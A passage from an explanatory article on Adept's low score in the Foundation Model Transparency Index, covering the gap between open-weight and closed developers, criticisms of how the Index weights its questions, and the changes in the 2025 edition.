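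Adept came last even though its weights were open and open developers tended to score higher. The association between openness and score was loose. The median open developer scored 59 and the median closed developer 53.5, but the means were closer, at 58.8 and 57.3. With only six open developers and eight closed ones, the size of the gap depends on the measure used. Without Adept, the open developers would average 64.

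The open developers' advantage was in the upstream scores, and much of it came from one topic, data labor and partners. Four of the six open developers earned all seven points on this topic. Three of those four (Microsoft, Mistral and the StarCoder group) had stated that they used no data labor from outside their own organization. Without this topic, the median upstream scores are almost the same, 11.5 for open developers and 11 for closed ones.

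Releasing weights earns very little in the Index by itself. All 14 developers disclosed a procedure for getting access to their model, and 13 let outsiders send it inputs. Open weights secure one point, for full access, which all six open developers earned, as did Aleph Alpha, which gives its weights to some customers. The other open developers got the rest of their upstream points by describing how they trained their models.

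Adept released Fuyu-8B's weights but disclosed little about how it built the model. Anyone who downloads Fuyu-8B can run it, test it and count its parameters, but can't tell from the weights where the images came from, who labeled them or what those people earned. Bommasani and colleagues caution that open weights don't necessarily mean transparency about data, computing power or use. Adept is the clearest example in v1.1, since every other open developer scored at least 15 upstream points.

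### How fair the comparison is

Some of the main objections to the Index predate Adept's report. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) criticized the first edition in the month it came out, in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, published on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. They argued that the choice of questions amounts to a hidden weighting. A developer can earn separate points for describing its model's limitations and for demonstrating them, while open weights and open training data together are worth 3 points out of 100. The critics acknowledged that they had a stake in the matter, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. The model scored 53, and by their count it deserved 85.

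Weighting the scores differently would probably not have moved Adept out of last place. It came last in all three groups, so it stays last however they are weighted. It also stays last if each of the 13 main topics counts equally, with 36% to Amazon's 41%. A much higher value for open model weights could change that. If full access counted for 10 points instead of 1, Adept would have 42 points and pass Amazon, and at 16 points it would pass Google too. A reader who thinks open weights matter that much could reasonably dispute Adept's last place, but not its score of 1 out of 32 upstream.

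The EleutherAI critique also objects that many of the questions suit a company running an online service but make little sense for a model that people download. It counts more than ten that didn't apply to BLOOM-Z, such as those on appeals by users whom the developer has penalized. This objection fits Fuyu-8B well. Adept earned none of the six points for enforcing its usage policy and for having a model behavior policy, whereas Amazon earned five. Without those six indicators, Adept would trail Amazon by 3 points instead of 8. Adept would still be last, however, and other open developers scored higher on these indicators, including Microsoft, which earned all six points for Phi-2.

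The Index applies the same standard to companies that sell to businesses and companies that sell to consumers. Bommasani and colleagues list this as a limitation, because business suppliers often give information directly to their customers, and only public disclosure earns points. Adept may have told its customers more than it told the public. But AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, IBM and Writer also sold mainly to businesses, and they scored between 56 and 75.

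Inexperience doesn't explain much of Adept's low score either. Eight of the developers had taken part in the first edition, where they could contest their scores, and Adept was one of six newcomers. The newcomers averaged 57.5, about a point less than the others, and without Adept they would have averaged 62.4. Still, a first score can be a poor guide to what a company will disclose later, and Adept never had a second attempt. Between the two editions, AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 and Amazon from 12 to 41, partly because the second edition let developers supply information themselves.

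Self-reporting is a more serious difficulty, because a company that puts little work into its answers can look more secretive than it is. The critics at EleutherAI called the Index "mostly pay-to-win", meaning that a company could raise its score by hiring people to write documentation, whether or not it was useful to anyone. Later evidence partly supports them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers, and concluded that effort considerably influences scores.

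A large staff was evidently not necessary, though. Bommasani and colleagues thank four people at Adept, four at Aleph Alpha, and three each at AI21 Labs, IBM and Microsoft. These numbers don't show how many hours anyone spent or who else helped, but they make it hard to blame Adept's score simply on too few people to answer.

The ranking leaves out the five companies that filed no report, and some of them might have scored lower than Adept. Inflection was among the three lowest scorers in the first edition, with 25 points or fewer. Another, xAI, tied for last place in 2025, when the researchers gathered the information themselves. The researchers did not approach DeepSeek or Alibaba, which develops Qwen, because they had no contacts among those companies' leaders. A company that the researchers did approach could avoid a low rank by not taking part.

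The researchers considered only companies, so they left out nonprofits such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, which often lead in transparency. Including these nonprofits would probably have raised the average and put Adept further below it.

### The December 2025 Index

For the third edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13, not including Adept. The mean score was 40.69, and scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM.

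Adept's 33 is not directly comparable with these scores, although it is close to DeepSeek's 32 and more than double the lowest. There are still 100 indicators, but the researchers rewrote most of them, added new subjects and raised the standard for several. For example, in v1.1 Adept earned four of the five points for the model's input types, output types, size, architecture and components. The 2025 edition combines all five into one indicator, so the same answers would earn Adept one point at most, and quite possibly none, because they left out the components.

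Other changes would affect a company like Adept. Developers must now name their five largest sources for each kind of training data, including licensed data, data from their own users and synthetic data. The researchers merged the old questions on limitations and trustworthiness into those on risk. They also replaced nearly all the indicators on impact, the topic on which Adept had tied for first. Converting the 33 into a 2025 score would require judging Adept's answers again by the new standards.

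The researchers also changed how they collected information. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to file reports, down from 74% in 2024. For six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers compiled the information themselves, using an AI agent to help find documents they had overlooked. So in 2025 a company in Adept's position could have earned points for statements in its model card even if it hadn't copied them into a form.

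For the same reasons, the fall in the mean from 58 to about 41 doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. Some certainly disclosed less. For example, Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's 37-point drop is harder to interpret, because both the questions and the author of its report changed.

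The five developers with open weights again outscored the closed ones on average, but their own scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Adept had stood out in 2024 for releasing open weights with little information about training, but some of the most widely used open models were now released the same way.

Adept earned no points on the content it used for training. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of that content. Companies must also record details of computing power and energy use in technical documentation for regulators, but they don't have to make it public.
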